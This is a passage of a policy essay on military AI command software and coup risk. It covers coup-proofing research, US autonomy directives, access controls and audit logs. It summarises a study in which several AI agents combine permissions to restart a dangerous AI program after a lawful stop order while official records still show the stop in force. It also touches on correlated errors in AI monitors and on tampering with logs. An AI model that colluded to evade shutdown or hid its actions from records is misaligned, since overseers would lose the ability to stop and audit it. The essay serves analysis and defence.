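*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), published since the Forethought report, comes closer to the layer. It studies AI agents that run data centres for a military, and distinguishes the part of a computer system that does the ordinary work from the "control plane", which determines how that work is set up and who may use it. An agent that can change the rules for admitting, routing or stopping work can control what the machines do without owning them. Administrative control of the layer gives the same kind of power over weapons and sensors.

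Their model has five agents, for planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and continuity of service. The question is whether they can get a dangerous AI program running again after the government has lawfully stopped it. No agent can do so alone from the normal starting state. But the scheduler can classify the program as critical and create a standby copy that the stop order does not cover, and the continuity agent can then start the copy. In a longer route, the planning agent can designate the program as critical, the cyber agent can void the stop order by flagging the official who issued it as unauthorised, and the continuity agent can then restart the original.

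Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents, and 10 of these groups can defeat the stop. The agents' emergency powers come in four parts, each of which a different office approves for a legitimate reason. No part is dangerous alone, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations are. An official who reviewed each agent or each part of the emergency powers separately, starting from the normal state, would find nothing wrong.

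Sahoo and Shenk draw the general conclusion that if permissions work the same way no matter who uses them, a group of agents can achieve exactly what one agent could with all their permissions. Dividing permissions among agents therefore offers no protection by itself. Suppose a strike system accepts any correctly formatted target, and a depot's software releases munitions against any valid request. Someone who can trigger both would find them no harder to misuse than a single system.

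Permissions can also accumulate. In the model, a flag left over from a routine audit reduces the longer route from three agents to two. If a military grants the layer's administrators extra access during a war and forgets to withdraw it, a future plotter likewise has one fewer person to persuade.

Sahoo and Shenk worked out their results by hand, without code or experiments, for a system they designed themselves. They study control of computing rather than targeting, and make no claim about political outcomes. They prove what follows if permissions work in a certain way, but do not establish how many military systems are built that way.

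### A calculation with invented numbers

An illustration shows how much the layer could matter. All its probabilities are invented.

Suppose that each of the four functions has one custodian, and that each custodian complies with an illegitimate order with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The probability that all four comply is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

or a little under 1 percent. Now suppose that the layer has a single custodian, who is exactly as reliable as the others and can task all four functions. The probability that the order succeeds is 0.3, about 37 times higher.

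The more reliable the custodians are, the more a plotter gains, in relative terms, from a layer that bypasses them. If *n* custodians would each obey the plotter with probability *p*, the layer multiplies the plotter's chances by 1/*p*ⁿ⁻¹. If each of the four obeys with probability 0.9, the factor is only about 1.4, because the partition gave little protection to begin with. If each obeys with probability 0.05, the factor is 8,000, although the chance of success after the change is still only 5 percent.

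A president can also dismiss a custodian who refuses and appoint another. Suppose the president can try up to three people in each post, and each independently complies with probability 0.3. The chance of filling a given post with someone compliant is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and the chance for all four is about 0.19. With the layer, the president has to fill only one post, so the chance is 0.657, about 3.5 times higher. The layer matters less here because the partition is already much weaker against someone who appoints the custodians. The calculation ignores the time dismissals take and the alarm they may cause, both of which favour the partition. Replacing people in four posts will probably attract more attention than replacing a single technical administrator.

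### If the custodians decide alike

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the custodians decide independently. If the four always make the same choice, they all comply with probability 0.3, the same as a single custodian, so the partition adds no protection for the layer to remove.

Real custodians probably fall in between. Suppose they make one shared decision with probability *c* and otherwise decide independently. The probability that all four comply is then 0.3*c* + 0.0081(1 − *c*).

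| Probability that they decide as one (*c*) | All four comply | Increase if one custodian can task all four functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 37 times |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 0.300 | none |

Even a 10 percent chance that the custodians decide as one makes the partition more than four times as likely to fail. The layer then multiplies the chance of failure by 8 instead of 37.

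In Singh's account, each officer acts on a guess about what the others will do, so officers refuse together while the government seems secure and comply together once they believe it has fallen. This suggests that *c* is high during a coup. De Bruin's cases of guards who resisted to protect their own positions suggest that *c* is lower, at least for armed forces with separate interests. A partition is therefore likely to work better if its custodians have different things to lose, and dividing control among four offices of the same ministry does not ensure this.

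The correlation can be built into AI custodians, because copies of one model will tend to respond to the same order in the same way. Sahoo and Shenk cite research finding that AI monitors of shared lineage share errors. They also warn against judging independence by labels. A backup system that relies on the same login service as the system it is meant to check is not independent, even if a different office runs it.

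If custodians would follow each other even without the layer, the view overstates what the layer changes. But if they decide alike because they all rely on the layer for information, as in the scenario of the hacked advice system, the layer has weakened the partition without bypassing any of them.

### If a function can refuse

The argument also fails if the functions do not carry out everything the layer sends them. In the example above, suppose the custodian of the strike function can still reject a task. The plotter then needs two consents, and the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.09. If all four custodians can refuse, and every order has to go through the layer, the plotter must persuade five people, including the layer's custodian. The probability is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, which is lower than it was without the layer.

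Whether control of the layer is control of the force therefore depends heavily on how the recipients of its instructions respond. Forethought described the military AI of 2025 as designed only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping its use legal. That supports the premise for the machines. It also invites the reply that control still requires people's obedience, since many tasks reach a pilot or an officer before they reach a weapon.

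Several designs would restore separate consent inside the software, so that refusal would not have to come from a person. Davidson suggested one on AXRP, in which one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. If one system had a secret loyalty, there would be little reason to expect the other to share it.

The best place for a refusal is probably the last step. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, blocking the earlier steps fails if someone has already completed them. Any set of restrictions that works from all six of their starting states must restrict the restart itself. This is partly because only one agent in the model can restart anything, but the reasoning also applies to weapons. A check on the release of a missile can still work after an administrator has changed the routing, whereas a check on who may add a target comes too late if the target is already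 on the list.

A custodian at the last step still needs a reason to refuse. In the model, the official record still shows the stop order in force after the agents have voided it, so the civilians who check it see nothing wrong. A strike officer who can reject any task but sees only the layer's description of the target is in much the same position. The officer's power to refuse counts as a separate consent only if the officer has some evidence that the layer's administrator cannot alter.

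Many people in defence would regard a component that refuses as faulty. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists suppliers' refusals and use restrictions among the ways companies can limit a state's military decisions. The concern is legitimate, since voters did not elect the supplier. But a ministry that replaces such suppliers with more compliant ones also makes its systems more likely to carry out whatever the layer sends them.

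## The view that authority stays with the chain of command

The Pentagon and Palantir hold that the software gives commanders information and passes on their decisions, while people keep the authority to order a strike. They reject the claim that whoever administers the layer controls the force. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that operators and their commanders are responsible for using AI tools lawfully, and that this responsibility does not lie "within the software itself."

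If that is right, the fourth premise of the argument for layer control, that whoever has administrative control decides what counts as the right authorisation, is false. An administrator decides which messages the software will accept, but not who is entitled to give orders.

### Sending an order and having the right to give it

A radio operator who transmits a general's order does not gain the general's authority. If the operator invents an order, it has no legal force, and soldiers who learn it was forged have no duty to follow it. The same is true of an MSS administrator. Commanders issue the rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, and changing a routing setting does not change those rules.

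President Trump made this distinction part of US policy on 5 June 2026, when he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. A technician with a password is not in that succession unless someone has designated him. Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their people use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this accountability lies within the military chain of command, not with an outside regulator.

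The Pentagon also disputes that there is a single system to capture. Its digital and AI office, quoted by CSIS, describes CJADC2 as "not a single system, but a series of interconnected capabilities". That is a claim about how the software is built. Even if it is true of CJADC2 as a whole, one platform could still join most of the functions that matter.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on American television in October 2026 that targeting is a process and that people who imagine AI picking the targets are wrong. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports him adding that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four, or about 14 seconds per strike. A person is still in charge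 of the plan, as Sankar says, but 49 others no longer see it being made.

The Pentagon's position is hard to fault as a statement of law, but a coup is control without lawful authority. The worry is that pilots, depots and drones will act on the orders of a plotter who seizes the layer, even though seizing it doesn't make the plotter the rightful commander. Those orders will look like any others if they arrive through the usual channel in the usual format. The difference between transmitting and holding authority protects a state only when somebody downstream can tell that an order lacks lawful authority and is prepared to stop.

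The distinction is even less useful in an executive takeover, because a president already stands at the top of the chain of command and no one has to forge anything. The issue is then whether a particular order is lawful, and the memorandum's reference to a "lawful objective" leaves open who judges that.

### What directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current debate starts from its January 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses force.

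The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, although the official who spoke to NOTUS said that under it a human operator has always been in the loop. Much of the text sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets on their own.

The directive does require three officials to approve those weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need a second round of approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions or intended targets take it outside the earlier approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases,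 ships and vehicles against incoming attacks.

The 2023 revision clarified this process more than tightened it. Advocates and experts told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the revision placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Outsiders also cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed.

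More basically, the directive applies only to weapons, so it would ordinarily not cover software that ranks weapons for an officer to choose from. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object to this reading in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. They argue that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, and that software will soon assign targets and decide when to strike them without an operator, yet officials still think of the drone or the missile. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it is inside a munition or commands one. Their concern is winning wars, but their proposal would also matter for coups. A substantial change to the layer's targeting algorithm might then need the consent of three senior officials, whereas today an administrator might install it as an update.

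NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

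A Senate committee had approved language of that kind on 10 June. Its draft of the annual defence bill would make the existing review a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would need a way to intervene or end an engagement, and systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

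### Access rights and logs

Those records are part of the technical half of the argument, which is that well-built software can enforce the chain of command better than paper and telephones did.

Each user has a role that determines which actions they can take. An analyst may accept a detection, for instance, but only a targeting officer may approve a strike. Each item of data also carries labels, such as its classification and the allies who may see it. A request goes through only if the user's role permits the action and their clearances cover every label on the item. So a supply clerk with a high clearance can read the report on the missile truck but cannot approve an attack on it. An allied officer whose role includes approving strikes cannot approve this one if the underlying imagery is for Americans only.

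The software can also log each user action, with the user's name, the time, the item and its value before and after. In the earlier example, an administrator shifted a target on the map by raising one sensor's variance from 25 to 2,500. The log would show both numbers and the administrator's name. If a staff officer in an older headquarters had quietly decided to distrust that sensor, nobody could have proved it later.

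One advantage of the layer is that plotters who have to work through it may leave many traces, which they would not if they agreed on something in a corridor. The directive similarly requires weapons' technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel."

But a log can stop a plot only if someone reads it, recognises what it shows and acts. A plotter who needs the layer for one night may not care what investigators find the following week. Logs are therefore more useful against a plot with a long preparation, in which people gather access rights or try out changes beforehand, than against one that begins and ends in hours. A slow executive takeover gives the people who read the logs more time to act, but it also gives the leader more time to replace them.

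Logs can also be false. Engineers can make tampering detectable by adding to each entry a checksum calculated from the previous entry, so that a changed entry no longer matches the ones after it. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every checksum, so the method works only if another office keeps a copy of the log, or at least of its latest checksum, where the administrator can't change it.

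### The army's own test case

In September 2025 an army official found that Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a command system, lacked both safeguards. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and is a separate programme from MSS. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, was building the prototype under a $100 million contract, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. Anduril said it had a working version in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

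Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the army's information office, reviewed the prototype's security and signed a memo on 5 September. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the army could not verify that the software was secure. According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and no log tracked what they did. The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the army had not assessed. One of them had 25 severe vulnerabilities in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment. Chiulli wanted the army to treat the system as a very high risk because an adversary might gain lasting access that nobody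 could detect.

Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes the memo's broader conclusion that the deficiencies lay in "fundamental security controls, processes, and governance."

Anduril replied that the memo was outdated and that the company had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir's spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Leonel Garciga, the army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, called the memo part of a process for finding and fixing weaknesses. He told Reuters (2025) that many fixes had taken days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

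None of them denied that the memo was accurate when Chiulli wrote it. Palantir's answer is narrower than the complaint, because a platform without coding flaws can still let every user see everything if whoever sets it up grants access that widely. Garciga's remark about the last application also concerns vulnerabilities, and does not show how far the army had got with access limits and logs.

It would be unfair to judge the software that US commands use in war by an early prototype, and MSS does restrict data by role, as Probasco reports. The episode also partly supports the Pentagon's view, since an official inside the army examined the system, objected in writing and got results. But it counts against the assumption that safeguards come with the software. The companies' system could direct artillery before it could record who was using it, so during that period no log could have shown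 whether anyone had misused it.

By August 2026 the army had put much effort into security. NGC2 now combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers on a common data layer, which the army had chosen Anduril to lead (DefenseScoop, 2026). At a large exercise in California, officials told reporters that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. The army had excluded suppliers that could not meet its requirements. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated.

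These measures address Chiulli's third complaint, about unverified software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, which reports them, does not cover the other two. It describes a simpler login for soldiers who had been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, but not what a soldier can see after logging in or whether anyone records it. The army may well have fixed both problems. The public account covers misbehaving software much better than misuse by people, and a plotter with administrative control would have valid credentials.

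### Someone has to stand after the layer

The Pentagon's view therefore depends on a person, or some check that the layer's administrator cannot alter, standing between the layer and the use of force. For now, several people usually do. Bondar and Mande count three to six people in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Any of them could refuse an order, as soldiers have sometimes done in past crises.

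Bondar and Mande describe these crews as a problem to solve. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war, and software, they write, is the only way to run so many with the people available. They add that nobody has fielded a drone that handles everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, although Russia has come close.

The arithmetic of separate consents applies to crews too, again with invented numbers. If each of five crew members independently has a one-in-five chance of stopping an unlawful strike, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If a single supervisor who is equally likely to stop the strike replaces the crew, the chance drops to 20 percent, and if the supervisor is removed too, nobody is left to refuse.

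The United States is moving in this direction quickly. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, its planners had near-term deadlines to firm it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These changes keep the chain of command but shorten the part of it that comes after the software.

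A person who remains in the process may also have too little time, as Defense One concluded after Minab. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics repeated this warning at a hearing in Washington in September. Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the Pentagon's National Defense University, go further in *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, and call it a mistake to rely on a human's final approval at all. They argue that by the time the software requests approval, it has already positioned forces and put the targets in order, so the human chooses from the options that are left.

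Their remedy is to write the commander's intentions into the software beforehand, as constraints and as weights that strengthen some kinds of behaviour and weaken others. Slow-changing goals, such as the operation's purpose and policy limits, would continue to guide the system as it adapted to events from moment to moment. Authority would then be "encoded, distributed, and executed across the architecture".

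This may be a sensible way to control fast machines, but it gives up the idea that authority lies outside the software. If the weights carry the commander's authority, whoever can change the weights can change what the force is authorized to do. Annett and Giordano seem to accept this, since they extend command authority to the configuration of the constraints. Administering the layer would then be a command position, and a state that took this view would want an accountable officer to hold it and someone able to overrule that officer.

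### Who checks the administrators

Role-based access and logs restrain ordinary users, but not an administrator who can grant roles, switch off logging or delete entries. The view therefore also depends on someone checking the administrators.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies can enforce the rule, it limits what a Palantir engineer could do secretly. The public text sets no comparable limit on the government's own administrators, although a classified annex was to follow.

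Some of the Pentagon officials who oversee military AI are closely involved with the systems they oversee. The directive assigns the chief digital and AI officer to monitor AI and cybersecurity in autonomous weapons. Since March 2026, on the deputy secretary's order, the same office has also been responsible for MSS, a responsibility it previously shared with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon's office for operational testing is more removed from the systems, and the Senate draft would have it assess autonomous systems, but the department's budget request for the year would cut its funding by two-thirds.

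Automatic monitoring does not remove the problem, because a tool that can quarantine a suspicious application can also quarantine a useful one, and someone must administer its settings too. Chiulli's memo suggests that an official who has a duty to judge a system, and does not need it to succeed, can be an effective check. However, Chiulli reported to the army's own leadership, and the public learned of the memo through a leak.

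These checkers may be enough against a rogue technician or colonel, but they are less effective against a president, who appoints the under secretaries and can dismiss them. Congress is the obvious outside body to review the records, and it has begun to ask for some of them. Its defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a provision on notification of waivers granted under directive 3000.09 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The Senate draft would add a repository of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association mentions no requirement in that draft to record who changed an access right or rerouted an approval, the entries an investigator of a coup would look for first.

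## The view that dividing functions costs more than it protects

A defence ministry could accept the risk that an administrator will one day turn the layer against the state and still build it, because a foreign army can also end a country's self-government. If dividing the functions makes defeat in war much more likely and prevents few coups, it leaves citizens worse off. Most of the evidence for this view comes from countries whose rulers feared their own armies and organised them to prevent coups.

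### Armies organised to prevent coups

Some states have the people, money and technology for a good army and still produce a bad one. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that regimes facing serious coup threats tend to adopt practices that waste their military power. The book compares two pairs of states at war: North and South Vietnam from 1963 to 1975, and Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Her *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) describes four areas in which an army built for war differs from one built to prevent coups. The last column of the table applies her scheme to software like MSS.

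| Area | Army built for war | Army built to prevent coups | What the software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By competence | By loyalty, and proven skill can end a career | Nothing directly |
| Training | Frequent and realistic | Rare, with few units at a time | Little |
| Command | One clear chain, with much authority in the field | Centralised, with overlapping chains | Could move decisions down or up |
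| Information | Flows up, down and between units | Restricted between units and distorted on the way up | Far more sharing |

South Vietnam's leaders had good reason to fear coups. Officers attempted one in 1960, two pilots bombed the presidential palace in 1962, and a coup in November 1963 removed President Ngo Dinh Diem. Diem had commanded corps and division commanders directly from the palace, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. He and a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, kept separate chains of command for the airborne troops, the marines and the rangers, so that they could call on the others if one force rebelled. Diem's supporters placed so many informers on the staffs of senior commanders that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their staffs. Thieu's government banned even informal communication among officers. In the first half of 1969, 66 percent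 of the manoeuvre battalions, the units that do the close fighting, did no training.

North Vietnam, a one-party state with almost no risk of a coup, organized its army largely for war, and it won. The victory alone is weak evidence, because foreign aid, the American withdrawal and much else also mattered. South Vietnam's 1st Division is stronger evidence. It operated next to the northern border, too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup, and its practices came to resemble North Vietnam's. The South's poverty or culture can't explain why the division differed from the rest of the South's army. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) finds a change over time in Iraq, whose military could fight quite effectively in the later years of the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein came to see the threats around him differently.

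Talmadge argues that rulers who guard against coups often hinder professional skill in their armies, because a skilled army is more dangerous to them. Quinlivan thought that such rulers encourage it. If Talmadge is right, guarding against coups reduces an army's fighting power more than Quinlivan's account suggests.

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) tested the general claim statistically in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*. According to Sudduth's (2016) research review, *Coup-proofing and civil war*, they paired attackers and defenders in military engagements and measured the number of attackers killed for each defender killed. An attacker that lost 300 soldiers while killing 200 would score 1.5. The more an attacker had coup-proofed its army relative to the defender, the higher this ratio was. Narang and Talmadge, in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat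 in War*, looked at who won whole wars. Regimes that coup-proofed appeared substantially less likely to win, even after accounting for regime type and material strength.

### Why contact between units matters

Rulers who fear coups damage their armies in several ways, and the most relevant to the layer is keeping units apart. Sudduth explains that when leaders split the military into rival organisations and stop them from training together, the units lose the regular contact they need to act together in battle.

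Rulers restrict communication between commanders because, as Talmadge observes, officers could also plot in the conversations they use to share battlefield reports. An artillery commander who can reach an air squadron within minutes to arrange a strike can reach it just as quickly to plan a coup. A ruler who blocks communication to prevent coups usually also prevents officers from coordinating strikes.

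CJADC2 is meant to increase such contact. If restricting contact makes armies worse, increasing it should make them better, and the small targeting cell's reported ability to match a 2,000-person cell is the kind of gain one would expect.

The same research gives less support to central control. Diem dealt directly with his division commanders to guard against coups, and this practice left officers passive long after he was gone. Software that shows everyone the battlefield moves an army towards Talmadge's model for war, but if headquarters uses it to choose the weapon for every truck, command moves away from that model. Her evidence favours sharing information widely and giving field commanders real authority, which is a narrower case for integration than its supporters may want.

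### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies were keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area to protect the Kurds. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how the crews involved came to have such different understandings of what was happening in the same airspace.

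The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that controlled the flights, knew that the helicopters were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The day's tasking order listed the Black Hawks' flights only "as required" because their schedules were uncertain. The pilots twice told the AWACS crew that they had unknown contacts on their radar, but nobody mentioned the helicopters. The Black Hawk crews heard none of this because they were on a different radio frequency.

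About seven minutes before the shootdown, the AWACS began receiving electronic signals that identified the helicopters as friendly. The fighters' own equipment showed no consistent friendly response, and investigators never established why. The lead pilot descended, looked at the Black Hawks for three or four seconds, and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds.

A common picture would probably have prevented the deaths, because another American crew already knew what the fighter pilots did not. Many of the corrections that followed addressed gaps in information. The task force added helicopter flight times to the tasking order, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades.

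Another safeguard failed besides information. An officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop an engagement, but the pilots did not report the unidentified aircraft to him as they were supposed to. He knew about the intercept anyway, but did not expect them to fire so soon. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from another officer in that role to break off an intercept. Officials told GAO that the rules were meant to slow such encounters down, and that the helicopters posed no threat that called for haste. GAO thought it difficult to predict whether a call to the officer would have changed the outcome.

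The case therefore supports both connecting units and having someone outside the cockpit who can say no. A system built mainly for speed could connect the units but leave that person less time to object. It could also spread a mistake. If the AWACS crew had labelled the helicopters as Iraqi, a common picture would have shown everyone the wrong label.

### When the counterweights fight each other

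Rival forces can also turn on each other. De Bruin found that counterweights make a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war, which is perhaps the most serious objection to dividing an army. In *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, De Bruin (2016) estimates that about 25 percent of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup. Because this is a share of civil wars, not of coup attempts, the chance that any one attempt starts a war may still be small.

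Sudan is the clearest recent example. Its long-time ruler, Omar al-Bashir, used militias to fight rebels in Darfur and reorganised some of them into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. The political scientist Brandon Bolte writes that Bashir saw the RSF as a guard against a coup by the regular army, and that he removed the RSF from the intelligence service's command. In 2019 the RSF helped the army overthrow Bashir.

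The army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, led a second coup in October 2021. Under the agreements that followed, the RSF was to merge into the army, but the two generals could not agree on how. The RSF attacked the army in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and more than 400 people died in the first 11 days. *Sudan's Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?* (Matthews, 2023) treats the attack as a failed coup that turned into a civil war. The army took 23 months to retake the presidential palace, according to ACLED's *Two years of war in Sudan* (2025).

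Bashir's counterweight failed to protect him and later fought the force it was supposed to balance. But an attempt to merge the two forces set off the war, which suggests that a state that divides its forces may be unable to reunite them peacefully. Bolte argues that Dagalo had every reason to resist, since a merger would have ended his autonomy and influence. According to GIGA, a German research institute, both forces were already under al-Burhan's formal command, but this evidently gave him little control over Dagalo's.

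Counterweights may make rebellion more likely too. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, found that states with more of them were significantly more likely to experience civil conflict. His later study of authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011, *Leader survival strategies* (Powell, 2017), found a considerable increase in the likelihood of civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but no change when it was low. His explanation is that leaders who fear a coup hesitate to send their protective units out to fight. A stable country that divides its forces as a precaution might avoid this risk, although a sample of authoritarian regimes is weak evidence about democracies.

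Automation could make fighting between counterweights worse, because soldiers are reluctant to shoot their compatriots and drones have no such restraint unless their makers build it in. The danger is greatest under a partition by commander, where each group of drones can fight on its own. If one system only finds targets and another only fires, neither can wage a civil war by itself. A partition by function resists a coup less strongly than a second army does, but it is also less likely to turn the coup into a war.

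### Rival armies and divided software

The rulers in these studies harmed their armies in several ways at once, most of them unrelated to software. A government could keep its targeting system separate from its strike system and still promote its best officers, hold large exercises and let everyone communicate freely. Statistical studies that measure coup-proofing by the number or strength of rival forces cannot isolate the harm done by that separation. A divided software system might delay each strike by a few seconds or might cripple an operation, and a loss ratio from wars between 1967 and 1999 cannot show which.

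Talmadge names the United States, Israel and North Vietnam among the militaries that have come very close to her model for war. Her work is good evidence that an army suffers when its officers may not speak to each other, but much weaker evidence about how much an army that already shares information gains by replacing eight or nine targeting systems with one. That gain could be large, but the evidence for it has to come from MSS itself, and independent figures are scarce.

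The benefits of dividing forces are just as hard to carry over. De Bruin notes that her book concerns countries where norms against coups are less established than in the United States. Anyone who dismisses the battlefield research because it comes from dictatorships should be equally careful with her finding that counterweights defeat coups.

States can sometimes make up for a weakened army. Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that leaders who have coup-proofed their forces compensate by forming alliances or by pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Dividing military AI functions might still be worthwhile if it led a state to form an alliance, but hardly if it led to another nuclear programme.

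Iraq's improvement during its war with Iran suggests that a government could also keep its forces divided in peacetime and relax the division when a war makes that necessary. This is harder with software, because MSS took seven years to reach its present form and a ministry could not start connecting its databases on the day of an invasion. It could build the connections in advance and leave some switched off, but then someone would be able to switch them on, and a plotter might need only that person's cooperation.

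### Seeing together and commanding together

The 1994 shootdown happened under a largely unified command. GAO's account shows that the air component controlled the fighters and also had tactical control of the army's helicopters, so its commander could direct the movements of both. The fighter pilots still did not know whose helicopters were in front of them.

Since forces under one commander can lack a shared picture of where friendly aircraft are, a shared commander is probably not needed to provide one. If every crew could see every friendly aircraft, but only the air commander could order a fighter to fire and only a depot commander could release its missiles, the F-15 pilots would have had the fact they needed without anyone gaining new power over the force. The shootdown alone therefore doesn't justify a single system that also assigns weapons.

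The separation gives up some of the benefit of MSS, which speeds up assigning weapons as well as finding targets. It also protects less than it seems to, because an administrator who tampered with the shared picture could mislead every commander who trusts it. Even so, deceiving several commanders is harder than bypassing them, because any of them might have another source of information.

### What a fair comparison would measure

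Battlefield measures don't capture how an army might act at home. Between 1964 and 1966, a succession of commanders in South Vietnam's northern region, including those of the 1st Division, sided with Buddhist and student protesters against the government in Saigon. A loss ratio doesn't reflect this, and a military inspector might well have called it indiscipline. Yet officers who refuse to act against protesters may be the last obstacle to an executive takeover.

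A fair comparison would put both risks on the same scale. Leaving other effects aside, joining the functions is worthwhile if

*w* × *d* × *L* > *a* × *s* × *H*

On the left, *w* is the yearly chance of a major war, *d* is how much integration lowers the chance of losing it, and *L* is the harm of defeat. On the right, *a* is the yearly chance that someone tries to seize power through the force, *s* is how much integration raises the chance of success, and *H* is the harm of a successful seizure.

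Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of war is 1 percent and that integration cuts the chance of defeat from 30 to 20 percent. The left side is 0.01 × 0.1 × *L*, or 0.001*L*. Suppose also that the yearly chance of an attempt to seize power is 0.1 percent, and that integration raises its chance of success from 0.0081, as in the earlier example of four independent custodians, to 0.3. The right side is about 0.00029*H*. Integration is then the better choice unless a seizure of power is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as defeat. If attempts are ten times as likely, the threshold falls to about 0.34, and division is better even if a seizure is only half as harmful as defeat. Nobody knows how often people will try to seize power with automated forces, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

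Integration may also affect the chance of a coup attempt. It could tempt more plotters by making a coup easier. But rival forces can provoke attempts through resentment and fight each other when an attempt fails, which favours integration if the alternative is a partition by commander.

Two of the terms can be tested by experiment. A military could run the same exercise three times with the same troops and weapons: once with separate systems, once with a shared picture but separate consent for targets, strikes and munitions, and once with everything joined. Each time, it would record how long each strike took, losses on both sides, attacks on friendly forces and strikes on the wrong buildings. The second version matters most because it would help separate the benefit of sharing information from the benefit of joining command. A test team with an administrator's credentials would then try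 to turn each version against a simulated government, while observers counted how many people had to agree and how many noticed in time to object.

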